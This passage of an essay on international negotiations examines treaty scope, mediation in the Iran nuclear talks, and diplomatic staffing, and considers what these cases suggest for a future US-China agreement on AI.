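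The treaty left out underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a vigorous underground test programme a condition of their support for the treaty in the Senate. Science for Peace counts tactical warheads and MIRVs among the weapons that a wider ban might have held back. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls the treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as "a theater of delusion", and argues that strategic arms talks could have started in 1963 instead of seven years later.

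But the realistic alternative in July 1963 was probably no treaty. The narrow treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China stayed out and kept testing in the air for years. The more serious criticism is that it reduced the very fallout that had made the public care about testing. Once the tests moved underground, governments felt much less pressure to ban all tests, and 33 years passed before they opened a comprehensive ban for signature. Nobody can say how much sooner that ban would have come if the fallout had continued, or whether an earlier ban would have been worth the additional illness.

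### Landmines and cluster munitions

In 1963 three governments narrowed their agreement to what all three could accept. Supporters of a landmine ban instead kept its broad scope and accepted that some countries would not join.

In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of the diplomats by asking the governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet begun to negotiate.

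Austria wrote a draft, and governments discussed it at a series of meetings over the next few months. States had to endorse the aim of a total ban before they could take full part in the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States asked for more time and for changes to the treaty, including an exception for mines in Korea. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, after less than three weeks, and 122 states signed it in December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. Moser and Rose's findings suggest that so many parties should have needed far longer, but the parties in the negotiations they studied had not all promised to accept the main term before talks began.

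Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted one in Dublin in May 2008, seven months early, and 94 states signed it in December. Wan and colleagues put the number of signatories at 111. They credit a goal agreed in advance, the two-year deadline, the possibility of voting, and the presence of civil society groups. Because the organisers changed all four at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

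Neither conference adopted its treaty by vote, but it was enough that the majority could have done so. The majority still made concessions to keep hesitant states on board. The cluster munitions treaty exempts some more precise weapons and, at the insistence of NATO members, lets its parties fight alongside countries that still use the banned ones.

The threat of a vote also made the deadlines work. Lechner and Wüthrich mention bargaining experiments in which formal deadlines brought the parties together faster, but in those experiments both sides normally lose if time runs out. In a body that decides by consensus, a government that wants no treaty gets its way when the deadline passes, so it has reason to wait. Axworthy's date reversed this, because the others would sign without a reluctant government if it did nothing. The worldwide trade round that began at Doha in 2001 also had a deadline,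 the start of 2005, but no group of members could finish the round alone, and the members missed it.

The drawback of this speed is that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters reply that a ban stigmatizes even the states that reject it. Wan and colleagues think that using cluster munitions now damages the user's reputation, though they note that Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly.

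Some members eventually left the treaties because Russia had never joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because they wanted mines for defence against Russia, which had never given them up. A treaty among willing states is quick to conclude, but its members must do without a weapon that their most likely enemy keeps, and they may agree to that only while an attack seems remote.

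### The cloning talks

Almost every government opposed cloning a human baby when France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly in August 2001 for a treaty against it. No country had an industry or an army that depended on the technique, and scientists had announced the first cloned sheep only four years earlier. These conditions should have made early agreement easy, if it ever is.

The dispute was over whether the treaty should also ban cloning human embryos for medical research. Some scientists wanted to do this without ever letting the embryos develop into a child. The United States, Costa Rica, Spain and others wanted a ban because the research meant creating human embryos and then destroying them. Britain, Belgium and China were among those that wanted to leave research to national law. In November 2003 each side had a proposal before the Assembly's legal committee. Iran, on behalf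 of Islamic states, moved to postpone the matter for two years, and the committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but by the end of 2004 governments had given up on a treaty.

The supporters of the narrow ban had tried what worked in 1963, leaving out the part that divided them. It failed because the parties ranked the outcomes differently, to judge by what they did:

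| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, July 1963 | A ban on all tests, each on its own inspection terms | A ban that leaves out underground tests | No treaty |
| Supporters of a broad cloning ban | A ban on all human cloning | No treaty | A ban on cloning babies only |
| Supporters of a narrow cloning ban | A ban on cloning babies only | No treaty | A ban on all human cloning |

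Narrowing a treaty shortens the negotiation only if the governments that want a broader one will accept the narrower text. Supporters of the broad cloning ban believed that a treaty banning only the cloning of babies would imply approval of research on cloned embryos. They also had a tactical reason to refuse it. Nearly everyone wanted the narrow ban, and once governments had it, they would have had little reason to negotiate the broader one, much as they lost interest in banning underground nuclear tests after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

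The General Assembly could decide by majority vote, so a consensus requirement can't explain why the cloning talks failed. Because opinion was split almost evenly, either side could use a vote to block the other but not to win a treaty worth having. The governments that wanted the narrow ban could have left and signed one among themselves, as the opponents of landmines had. But they had less reason to, since each could already ban the cloning of babies at home, and a treaty would have added little unless it covered the countries where a determined cloner might go.

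In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Each government could decide which forms met that description, and Britain, which had voted against the declaration, said its research would continue as before.

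## What can a mediator do about timing?

A mediator is a third party that carries messages between negotiating sides, proposes terms or offers guarantees. A mediator could not have saved the cloning talks, which failed because no text would have suited both camps. But mediators can help when the parties would accept the same terms but don't know it, when they doubt that the other side will deliver, or when a leader could accept a proposal but not from an enemy. Only some of this help can open a diplomatic window or keep it open longer.

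### Which kinds of help can open a window

A mediator cannot open a diplomatic window by drafting terms, because whether a window opens does not depend on having a text ready. But a good drafter finds acceptable terms sooner, which matters when time is short.

Carrying messages between governments usually doesn't change what they will accept. But if a government is refusing a deal because it misjudges its opponent, accurate information may change its position. Norman Cousins helped Kennedy and Khrushchev correct some of their misjudgments of each other before the 1963 test ban.

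A mediator can open a diplomatic window by giving a leader political cover. A leader can sometimes accept a proposal from a friendly country that he would have to reject from a rival, because voters and generals at home see accepting it as a favour to a friend rather than as surrender.

A mediator can also open a window by guaranteeing an exchange. Suppose a government must hand over uranium that it values at 6 in return for reactor fuel worth 10, and it thinks the other side will deliver with probability q. If it ships the uranium first, its expected gain is 10q − 6, so it refuses when q is below 0.6. If a neutral country instead holds the uranium and will return it should the fuel never come, the expected gain is 4q. This is positive however little the government trusts the other side, as long as it trusts the neutral country.

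Some mediators can also apply pressure. Zartman and de Soto call this "manipulation" in *Timing Mediation Initiatives* and think it suits powerful states, because small states and private organisations have little aid to offer and few sanctions to threaten. One of their examples is the American arms deliveries to Israel in 1973, which restored a stalemate on the battlefield and so, in their view, led to the later withdrawals from Sinai. *Ripe, Ready or Strategic?* (Yawanarajah, 2016) reviews research on civil wars which found that mediators with leverage produce more settlements, but that forced settlements tend to fail once the leverage is gone if they don't match the military balance.

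When no deal is possible, a mediator can still keep the two sides in contact. This doesn't open a window, but it means that when one opens, the two sides don't have to spend months finding a channel they trust.

### When to step in

Zartman and de Soto tell mediators to look first for a stalemate that hurts both sides, and they regard a failed escalation as the best evidence of one. If the parties are stuck but do not see it, the mediator should persuade them that they are, for example by asking how long they can bear the harm. If there is no stalemate, a strong mediator may try to create one. Otherwise the mediator should regularly remind the parties that help is available, which Zartman and de Soto call positioning. Chester Crocker did this for six years before the conflict over Namibia was ready for settlement. Zartman and de Soto also warn mediators against wanting a deal more than the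 parties do, because the parties can then control the mediator.

The rival view is that mediators should start early, before the parties have hurt each other badly or staked their reputations on winning. *In the nick of time* (Regan and Stam, 2000) tested how the timing of mediation affected the length of disputes between states since 1945. Mediation soon after a dispute began had the best chance of shortening it. Mediation after that first period was followed by longer disputes, but much later it shortened them again. Regan and Stam also found that keeping the same mediators was better than bringing in new people for fresh ideas.

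Mediation's poor results in the middle of a dispute may not be the mediators' fault. Easy disputes end early, so those that still need a mediator later may be the ones that would have lasted longest anyway. Yawanarajah raises another difficulty, which is that nobody knows whether "early" means a number of months or a set of conditions.

She concludes that a mediator can do something useful at any stage by choosing the right method. For the period before any violence, she recommends quiet technical advice from officials to their counterparts, because few governments would accept a high-level peace initiative at that point. Zartman and de Soto also say that an unripe conflict is no reason for inaction, and they differ from her mainly in how much they expect early work to achieve. Her claim is hard to test, because one can blame any failure on the mediator's choice of method.

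Iran's nuclear programme allows a better comparison because several mediators worked on much the same dispute over sixteen years. Enriched uranium can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, be used in bombs. Iran insisted on its right to enrich, while the United States and its allies feared that it wanted a weapon.

### Brazil and Turkey in Tehran, 2010

In 2009 a small reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes was running out of fuel, which has to be enriched to about 20%. That October, France, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known together as the Vienna Group, offered a swap. Iran would export 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and later receive fuel for the reactor. Iran agreed in principle, then objected to sending its uranium away before the fuel arrived.

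President Lula of Brazil and Prime Minister Erdogan of Turkey took up the proposal in the spring of 2010. Their main asset was their standing in Tehran. Diehl, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites a Tehran University researcher who thought Iran's government could more easily win public support for a proposal from Lula and Erdogan than for one from the nuclear powers. Brazil had its own reasons to try, including trade with Iran and its hope of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

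Brazil and Turkey's chances of brokering a fuel swap with Iran looked uncertain until the last moment. Crail (2010) reports in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that three days before the deal, Lula put the odds at 99% and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, put them at 30%. Erdogan said the same day that he would not travel because Iran had not changed its position, but he changed his mind two days later.

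The three governments signed the Tehran Declaration on 17 May. Under the text in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), Iran would deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey within a month of a final agreement and receive 120 kilograms of fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and Turkey would return it on request if the other side broke the terms. This kind of guarantee can open a diplomatic window, and Iran gave up its main objection in return for it.

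The next day the five permanent members of the Security Council circulated a draft resolution with new sanctions. The swap had lost much of its value to them since October, because Iran had continued to enrich:

| | October 2009 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's low-enriched uranium | About 1,600 kg | About 2,430 kg |
| Share that the swap would remove | 75% | 49% |
| Left in Iran after the swap | About 400 kg | About 1,230 kg |

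If Iran enriched it further, 1,200 kilograms was roughly enough for one bomb. The original swap would have left Iran with well under that amount, but the same swap in May would have left it with about that much. Iran had also begun enriching to 20% in February. Its atomic energy chief promised then to stop if foreign countries supplied the fuel, but on the day of the declaration he said enrichment would continue.

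Brazil felt cheated because President Obama had written to Lula on 20 April that exporting 1,200 kilograms of uranium would reduce tension, and had urged him to press the idea of holding it in Turkey. The Brazilian foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said nobody had told him that the deal depended on an end to 20% enrichment. American officials replied that they had raised the subject with Brazil, and that the letter was never meant to state their full position because nobody had asked Brazil and Turkey to negotiate for the Vienna Group. But Iran had already been enriching to 20% for two months when Obama wrote, and its stockpile had been growing all along. The letter makes it plausible that Washington had not expected Iran to say yes, as Amorim suspected.

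Obama's letter had also said that the United States would go on pursuing sanctions. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton claimed that Iran had signed only because the Security Council was about to publish its draft. If she was right, Iran had made a concession because of the threat of sanctions, and Washington could accept it only by giving up that threat. Washington had spent weeks persuading Russia and China to support sanctions and might not have been able to do so again.

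Hours before the Security Council voted, the IAEA received a letter from the Vienna Group listing nine objections (Crail, 2010, *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion*). The Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. Turkey's ambassador called the declaration "a new and important window" for diplomacy, according to the UN Department of Public Information's summary of the debate, *Statements by National Governments Regarding the Adoption of UN Security Council Resolution* (2010). France's ambassador said Iran was using the declaration to buy time. Iran then put off talks until at least late August as "punishment".

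Washington had been willing to accept these terms in October, but Tehran backed out. By the time the mediators persuaded Tehran to accept them in May, Washington no longer would. The mediators had not checked whether Washington's position had changed.

### Oman's back channel and the agreement of 2015

Oman had good relations with both the United States and Iran, and had helped free three American hikers held in Iran. In July 2012 it hosted a secret meeting between American and Iranian officials in Muscat, and a meeting of more senior officials followed in March 2013. Because the talks were secret, neither side had to defend them at home or explain them to its allies.

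By then the dispute was hurting both governments more than it had in 2010. American and European sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by roughly half, and Iran had thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran wanted sanctions relief and acceptance of its enrichment programme, while the United States wanted to keep Iran well away from a bomb. At the March meeting, the Americans indicated they might accept limited enrichment in Iran, which they had refused for years. In June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the country's isolation.

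The channel was already working when Rouhani took office in August 2013, and on 24 November Iran and six powers concluded an interim agreement in Geneva. Iran stopped enriching to 20% and limited other parts of its programme in return for modest sanctions relief. The parties meant to reach a final agreement by July 2014. They missed that deadline and two later ones, in November 2014 and at the end of June 2015, before finishing on 14 July 2015. The missed deadlines did little harm because the interim limits stayed in force, so neither side gained much by stalling. The final agreement limited Iran for fifteen years to enriching to 3.67% and keeping 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

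Oman's role had largely ended by the time of the Geneva agreement. Its contribution is easiest to see in how quickly the two sides reached that agreement, less than four months after Rouhani's inauguration. They might have done so without Oman, since the six powers were already meeting Iran openly. But those meetings had produced little, and the Americans had first hinted at their concession in Muscat.

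### The attempt to revive the agreement, 2021 and 2022

President Biden wanted to return to the 2015 agreement, and talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran refused to meet with the Americans, so European Union diplomats led by Enrique Mora carried proposals between the delegations. The EU was already the agreement's formal coordinator and had an existing text to work from.

The United States wanted Iran to return to the limits in the 2015 agreement, while Iran wanted sanctions lifted and an assurance that the next president would not withdraw again. Biden could not give that assurance because the agreement was not a treaty, and he had no prospect of finding 67 senators to support a new one that was. The EU could not guarantee this either, because it could not bind a future American government or offset American sanctions if they returned.

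The talks stopped for five months after Iran's presidential election in June 2021. By March 2022 the negotiators had most of a text. Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, then demanded that Western sanctions not affect its trade with Iran. It soon softened the demand, but Washington and Tehran still disagreed over the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and over an IAEA inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. In August the EU proposed what it called a final text, but neither government accepted the other's changes. That autumn, Iran's violent response to protests at home and its supply of drones to Russia made a deal much harder for Biden to defend.

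### The talks that ended in air strikes

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and wrote to Iran's supreme leader in March, proposing talks with a two-month limit. Oman again carried messages, and its foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, mediated five rounds in Muscat and Rome between 12 April and 23 May. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67%, then said the next day that enrichment must end. Iran was willing to discuss limits on enrichment but insisted on enriching at home.

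A sixth round of talks was due on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership on the 13th, and the United States bombed three of the sites on the 22nd. Israel was not part of the talks but could end them by force. Zartman and de Soto advise mediators to identify such spoilers before negotiations begin. Oman could easily identify Israel as one, but had no way to restrain it.

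Oman mediated again in Muscat and Geneva in February 2026. On February 27, Albusaidi told American television that a deal was within reach and that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Albusaidi's optimism recalls Lula's 99% estimate. A mediator hears what each side is willing to tell it, and has reason to sound hopeful in public because that may keep the talks going. The attack alone doesn't show whether Washington had been negotiating only to gain time or had judged Iran's offer too small.

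The war brought in new mediators. Pakistan led the effort that produced a memorandum in June, which gave the two sides 60 days, with a possible extension, to reach a final settlement (Subash, 2026, *US-Iran technical negotiations to resume next week*). The memorandum soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. By 1 December the two sides had been deadlocked for months, and a Qatari official spoke only of "ongoing communications" (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*). Iran's ambassador in Islamabad said Qatar and Pakistan were still passing proposals to Tehran (Yeni Şafak, *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*). These channels kept the two sides in contact but had not opened a window for a settlement. Zartman and de Soto also describe a risk in having several mediators, which is that rivals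 undercut one another and the parties play them off, unless the mediators agree on one to take the lead.

### Did the mediator make the difference?

| Mediation | What the mediator had | US position on enrichment in Iran | What Iran wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Turkey, 2010 | Iran's trust, and a place to hold the uranium | Suspend it all, although the swap itself did not require this | Fuel, and no new sanctions | A declaration, then sanctions |
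| Oman, 2012–13 | Both sides' trust, and secrecy | Limited enrichment might be acceptable | Enrichment and sanctions relief | Interim deal, then the 2015 agreement |
| EU, 2021–22 | A formal role and an existing text | Return to the 2015 limits | Sanctions relief that would last | No deal |
| Oman, 2025–26 | Both sides' trust | Mostly that it must end | Enrichment and sanctions relief | Air strikes |

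Oman mediated both the successful talks and the ones that ended in war, in the same capital and with much the same standing in Washington and Tehran, so its skill cannot explain the difference. The American position on enrichment explains more, since the only agreement came after Washington had moved towards accepting some of it. But that was not enough by itself. Washington also accepted limited enrichment in 2021, but the EU's attempt at mediation failed after the American withdrawal of 2018 had made Washington's promises less credible.

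The comparison is limited because these are four rounds of one dispute, and each failure changed the next attempt. Oman's task also changed, since the 2012 talks were secret but in 2025 Israel knew the date of the next round. And even if a mediator cannot produce a deal alone, the parties may still have needed a mediator. The evidence fits a modest view of mediation, in which a good channel lets governments act quickly once they are willing to accept the same terms, and a guarantee can sometimes bring them to that point if the mediator controls something that matters, as Turkey would have controlled the uranium.

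### Who might mediate on AI

The United States and China do not need a messenger as badly as the United States and Iran did, since they have embassies in each other's capitals and their officials have already discussed AI face to face. A third party would be more useful for providing political cover, drafting technical text or offering guarantees. None of the likely mediators could put much pressure on either power.

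Switzerland has long experience as a host and go-between, and American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Switzerland provided the venue but did not mediate, because the two governments spoke directly. Singapore has come closer to drafting text. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries, who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. The list is not binding, but officials can draw on its technical language, which American and Chinese experts helped to write.

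Among the Gulf states, Qatar has mediated most recently, in the Iran talks and as the main mediator over Gaza. The Gulf states also have a commercial interest in AI. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have invested in leading American AI companies, and the Emirates want large supplies of American chips. A mediator with its own interests can still be useful, as Brazil was up to a point, but Beijing might doubt that a government so dependent on American technology would keep its secrets or hold anything in trust.

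The clearest case of a mediator helping states agree on a text about AI is the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who later became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, chaired those talks in 2017 and 2018 and steered them to a first set of guiding principles. He acted as a formulator, in Zartman and de Soto's sense. The principles were easier to accept because they were non-binding.

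American and Chinese experts have met in unofficial dialogues since at least 2019, when the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began one on AI and national security. In March 2024, leading scientists agreed on proposed red lines in Beijing as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Such meetings resemble the quiet technical work that Yawanarajah recommends before a crisis. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject experts had discussed in such dialogues. No public record shows that the idea reached the two leaders through the dialogues, and neither government has credited any outside mediator with an agreement on AI.

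## Does it matter how many trained staff governments and secretariats have?

Outside experts can suggest ideas for an agreement, but officials have to turn them into a text that their own ministries will accept. Officials do much of this work before formal talks begin. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists "pre-negotiation capacity" among the things a government can lose, along with trained people, routines and professional relationships.

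Before a window opens, staff can draft articles and get the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies to agree on them. They can also settle technical questions, so that leaders have only a few choices to make. Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of test ban inspections, they would still have faced technical questions. Once talks begin, staff follow drafting groups that meet at the same time. They also work out how to verify the terms, as scientists from American nuclear laboratories did for the 2015 Iran deal.

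Suppose an open window has a 5% chance of closing each month. If officials need M months to finish a text, the chance that the window is still open when they finish is 0.95^M.

| Months needed to finish a text | Chance that the window is still open |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 12 | 54% |
| 18 | 40% |

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a window opens at all. The overall chance of an agreement is then 8% if the text takes 18 months and 17% if it takes three. Doubling the chance of a window would help about as much, raising the 8% to 16%. Preparation could therefore matter a great deal, but it would still achieve nothing where leaders never want a deal.

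The Chernobyl conventions drew on guidelines that experts had written before the accident. Preparation also helped with the plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, which the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed in three days in September 2013, about three weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. The American threat of air strikes created the will to agree, but Holum, the last director of the US arms control agency, argues in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that the task would have been much harder without the expertise and procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

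### Larger delegations and signatures

The most direct statistical evidence comes from Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*. They studied 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 to test whether states with more diplomats signed sooner. They measured diplomatic staff by the size of each state's mission to the United Nations in New York and, for 13 prominent treaties, by the size of its delegation near the start of the talks. They estimated how fast states signed and ratified with a Cox model, the same type of model that Moser and Rose used.

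| Difference between two states | Rate of signing |
|---|---|
| One more diplomat at the UN mission | 0.8% to 1.9% higher |
| A UN mission of 19 instead of 2 | 14% to 37% higher |
| One more delegate at the talks on a treaty | 1.5% to 5.3% higher |

The lower figures come from models that adjust for differences in wealth, democracy and legal system. In those models, neither measure had a significant effect on ratification. The effect on signature was modest compared with that of a treaty's subject, as states signed security treaties at more than twice the rate of environmental ones.

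Elsig and Milewicz think that diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to it because they see their own wording in the text and feel bound by the concessions they have traded with colleagues. One of their examples does not quite fit this explanation. A Brazilian negotiator of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, was pleased that one article matched his instructions almost word for word. But Brazil had hesitated to propose that wording, so he was probably pleased to get what his government wanted rather than to have written it.

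Staff numbers may also reflect a state's power or its interest in a treaty. The size of a state's UN mission has a correlation of 0.858 with its material power, so the two are hard to separate. The correlation is only 0.21 for delegations to particular talks, which Elsig and Milewicz take as evidence that powerful states' interest in treaties does not explain their result. But a weak state that badly wants a treaty may also send more people to negotiate it. And because all 52 treaties came from talks that succeeded, the study can't show whether more staff would have rescued failed talks.

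A larger staff may also produce treaties that the government has little interest in ratifying, if diplomats push for signatures partly for their own reasons. *Diplomats Want Treaties* (Poulsen and Aisbett, 2015) examines diplomats' own agendas and perks as a reason why governments negotiate investment treaties.

### How small delegations cope

The American mission to the UN averaged 116 representatives over the period that Elsig and Milewicz studied, compared with about ten across all states. Wealth is only part of the reason, since Cuba averaged 40, more than Britain's 36.

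A delegation of two cannot attend three drafting groups at once. Developing countries often depend on the organisers for travel money, and some send a diplomat from a nearby embassy instead of a specialist from the capital. Under a consensus rule, such a delegation can block a text but has less chance to shape it. It may also object late because it was absent when the others settled the wording.

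Small states cope with having few trained staff by choosing a few issues and sharing the work. The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, negotiates on climate change for about 40 island and coastal countries and has drawn on lawyers from a London legal charity. In 1994 it submitted the first draft protocol in the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol. The final treaty required much smaller emissions cuts than the alliance had proposed, so good drafting did not make up for its lack of power.

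Training also helps. Countries that are good at multilateral diplomacy teach multilateral negotiation to new diplomats and often give them several postings connected with international organisations. The American Academy of Diplomacy's *Bringing America's Multilateral Diplomacy into the 21st Century* cites the Nordic countries as successful examples.

### The American arms control agency

Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961. Its director could take a disagreement with the Secretary of State to the president. Holum thinks this direct access was vital because the armed forces and the Defense Department tend to oppose any limit on American weapons. The agency also employed scientists and kept a detailed record of past negotiations.

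Supporters of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) credit it with several major agreements. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) argues that without ACDA there would have been no test ban in 1963 and no Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee makes the same claim about SALT I, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the comprehensive test ban. According to that testimony, ACDA was also long alone in calling for the extension of the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which President Clinton approved in 1993. This lone stance is better evidence of the agency's influence than a treaty that several departments already wanted.

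The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* credits Ronald Reagan's military build-up with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations in the 1980s. Both sides choose cases that suit them. The agency existed throughout nearly four decades of progress and failure, so its existence alone cannot explain either. It also had no power over a president who disagreed, as when Nixon blocked its plan to stop MIRVs.

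The Clinton administration merged ACDA into the State Department in 1999. Holum helped design the merger, but by 2013 he thought it had failed. Technical experts had retired or left, and the department preferred generalist diplomats who changed jobs every few years. He thinks a scientist can learn to negotiate more easily than a generalist can master arms control during a three-year posting. Ratz also concluded in *Organizing for Arms Control* that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decisions.

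Political leaders caused some of the damage. John Bolton, who took charge of the merged bureaus in 2001, disliked formal arms control and gave the offices that worked on it little to do. In 2005 and 2006, the department combined three bureaus with 30 offices into two with 26. According to FEDweek, congressional auditors found that the department had set no clear measures of success and that some offices still had the wrong number of staff for their work.

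The Obama administration nevertheless negotiated New START, which the US and Russian presidents signed in 2010. Holum counts this as a major achievement, although it weakens his case for an independent agency. One explanation is that other departments had the necessary experts. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) observed that arms control expertise had already spread widely through the government.

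During Trump's first term, the State Department office that negotiates and carries out nuclear disarmament treaties shrank from 14 people to four, according to Borger's *US arms control office critically understaffed under Trump, experts say*. Biden still extended New START quickly, but an extension required far less staff work than a successor treaty would have.

### The cuts of 2025

On 11 July 2025 the State Department began laying off about 1,350 employees in the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he wanted a more efficient department and that some of the posts were already vacant or soon would be (Fortune, 2025). His plan also merged the bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. Kimball (2025) reports that current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity, partly because one assistant secretary would do the work of two. The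 Carnegie Endowment (2025) was less worried about the merger itself, since the two bureaus overlapped, and thought that funding and support for the staff would matter much more.

The department also cut staff who worked on AI. It fired all five civil servants in the office of its special envoy for critical and emerging technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It had been expected to move AI specialists from that office and a science office into its cyber bureau, but a former official told Nextgov that both offices had been largely eliminated (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025).

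The department has since opened a Bureau of Emerging Threats. In Senate testimony in March 2026, Under Secretary DiNanno (2026) called the reorganisation of his bureaus one of the department's most strategic changes. The new bureau gives AI a formal place in the department, but replacing specialists who knew both the subject and their foreign counterparts takes longer than opening a bureau.

The department also lost many of its most senior diplomats. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) gives an estimate by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, that the senior ranks fell from about 1,200 to 725 by October 2026. The union's *Trust is Gone* (2026) found that nearly nine in ten survey respondents thought changes since January 2025 had made their work harder. The survey is weak evidence, because only 1,061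 of 6,400 members replied and unhappy members may have been more likely to reply. The department says the changes have made American diplomacy quicker and more effective.

Hansler (2026) reports in *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out* that Trump's relatives and business associates led the most sensitive talks, often without teams of experienced diplomats. These envoys are less well placed to write an inspection annex, but they can speak for the president, which Kim Jong Il's experts could not do for their leader in 2000. Still, the cuts to diplomatic staff do not explain why New START expired, since Trump could have accepted Putin's one-year offer with hardly any staff work.

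### Secretariats and the bodies that would serve an AI agreement

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit that began with three posts, and in 2022 the convention's members agreed to add a fourth. The organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff, including inspectors. This gap mostly results from what governments were willing to accept. Negotiators spent more than six years on a verification protocol for biological weapons and had a draft of about 200 pages when the United States rejected it in 2001. Without agreed inspections, governments had no need to hire inspectors. But the unit's small size now makes a future agreement harder to prepare, because it has few people to study how inspections might work.

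An AI agreement would need treaty lawyers and diplomats as well as engineers who can test models, and these people mostly work in different places. The UN opened its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, so the panel relies on a secretariat for much of the organising and drafting. It is hard for the UN to add such staff because its 2026 budget cut nearly a fifth of the posts it pays for.

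Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models. Their engineers could help decide what an inspector should look for, but neither institute exists to negotiate treaties. In 2025 the United States kept a team of testers while it dismissed diplomats who could have taken their findings into talks. Goodby and Koplow's *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* proposes a new agency that would bring together expertise on verification, cyber issues and AI.

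Smaller states have started to build capacity too. Denmark appointed a technology ambassador in 2017. In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda produced a guide to AI governance for the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 countries, so that no member has to start alone.

### Staff or political will?

Governments hire negotiators when they want agreements, so staff numbers may reflect political will rather than have an effect of their own. The talks on conventional forces in Europe help separate the effects of staffing and political will. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and Warsaw Pact delegations met in Vienna to discuss troop cuts in central Europe. They never reached an agreement, partly because they could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced large cuts of his own. New talks opened in March 1989 and produced a treaty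 in November 1990, although they covered more countries and several kinds of weapons.

Both alliances had experienced negotiators throughout, so a shortage of staff can't explain the sixteen years of failure. The change in Soviet policy explains much more. But diplomats had gained experience in the earlier talks and learned which questions about counting and inspection they would have to answer. Without that experience, the treaty might have taken longer than twenty months to negotiate, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

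The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva suggests that having trained staff is not always enough. Its 65 members decide by consensus and have diplomats in the city all year, yet they have not negotiated a treaty since the comprehensive test ban of 1996.

Better evidence would come from staffing changes unrelated to a government's view of the proposed agreement. For example, a trust fund might pay for delegates from countries below a certain income, and researchers could compare countries just below the limit with those just above it. They would need to include failed talks and measure the time from when leaders accept the main terms to when officials finish the text. If staffing itself matters, the better-staffed governments should finish sooner even when their leaders are no keener on the agreement than other leaders.

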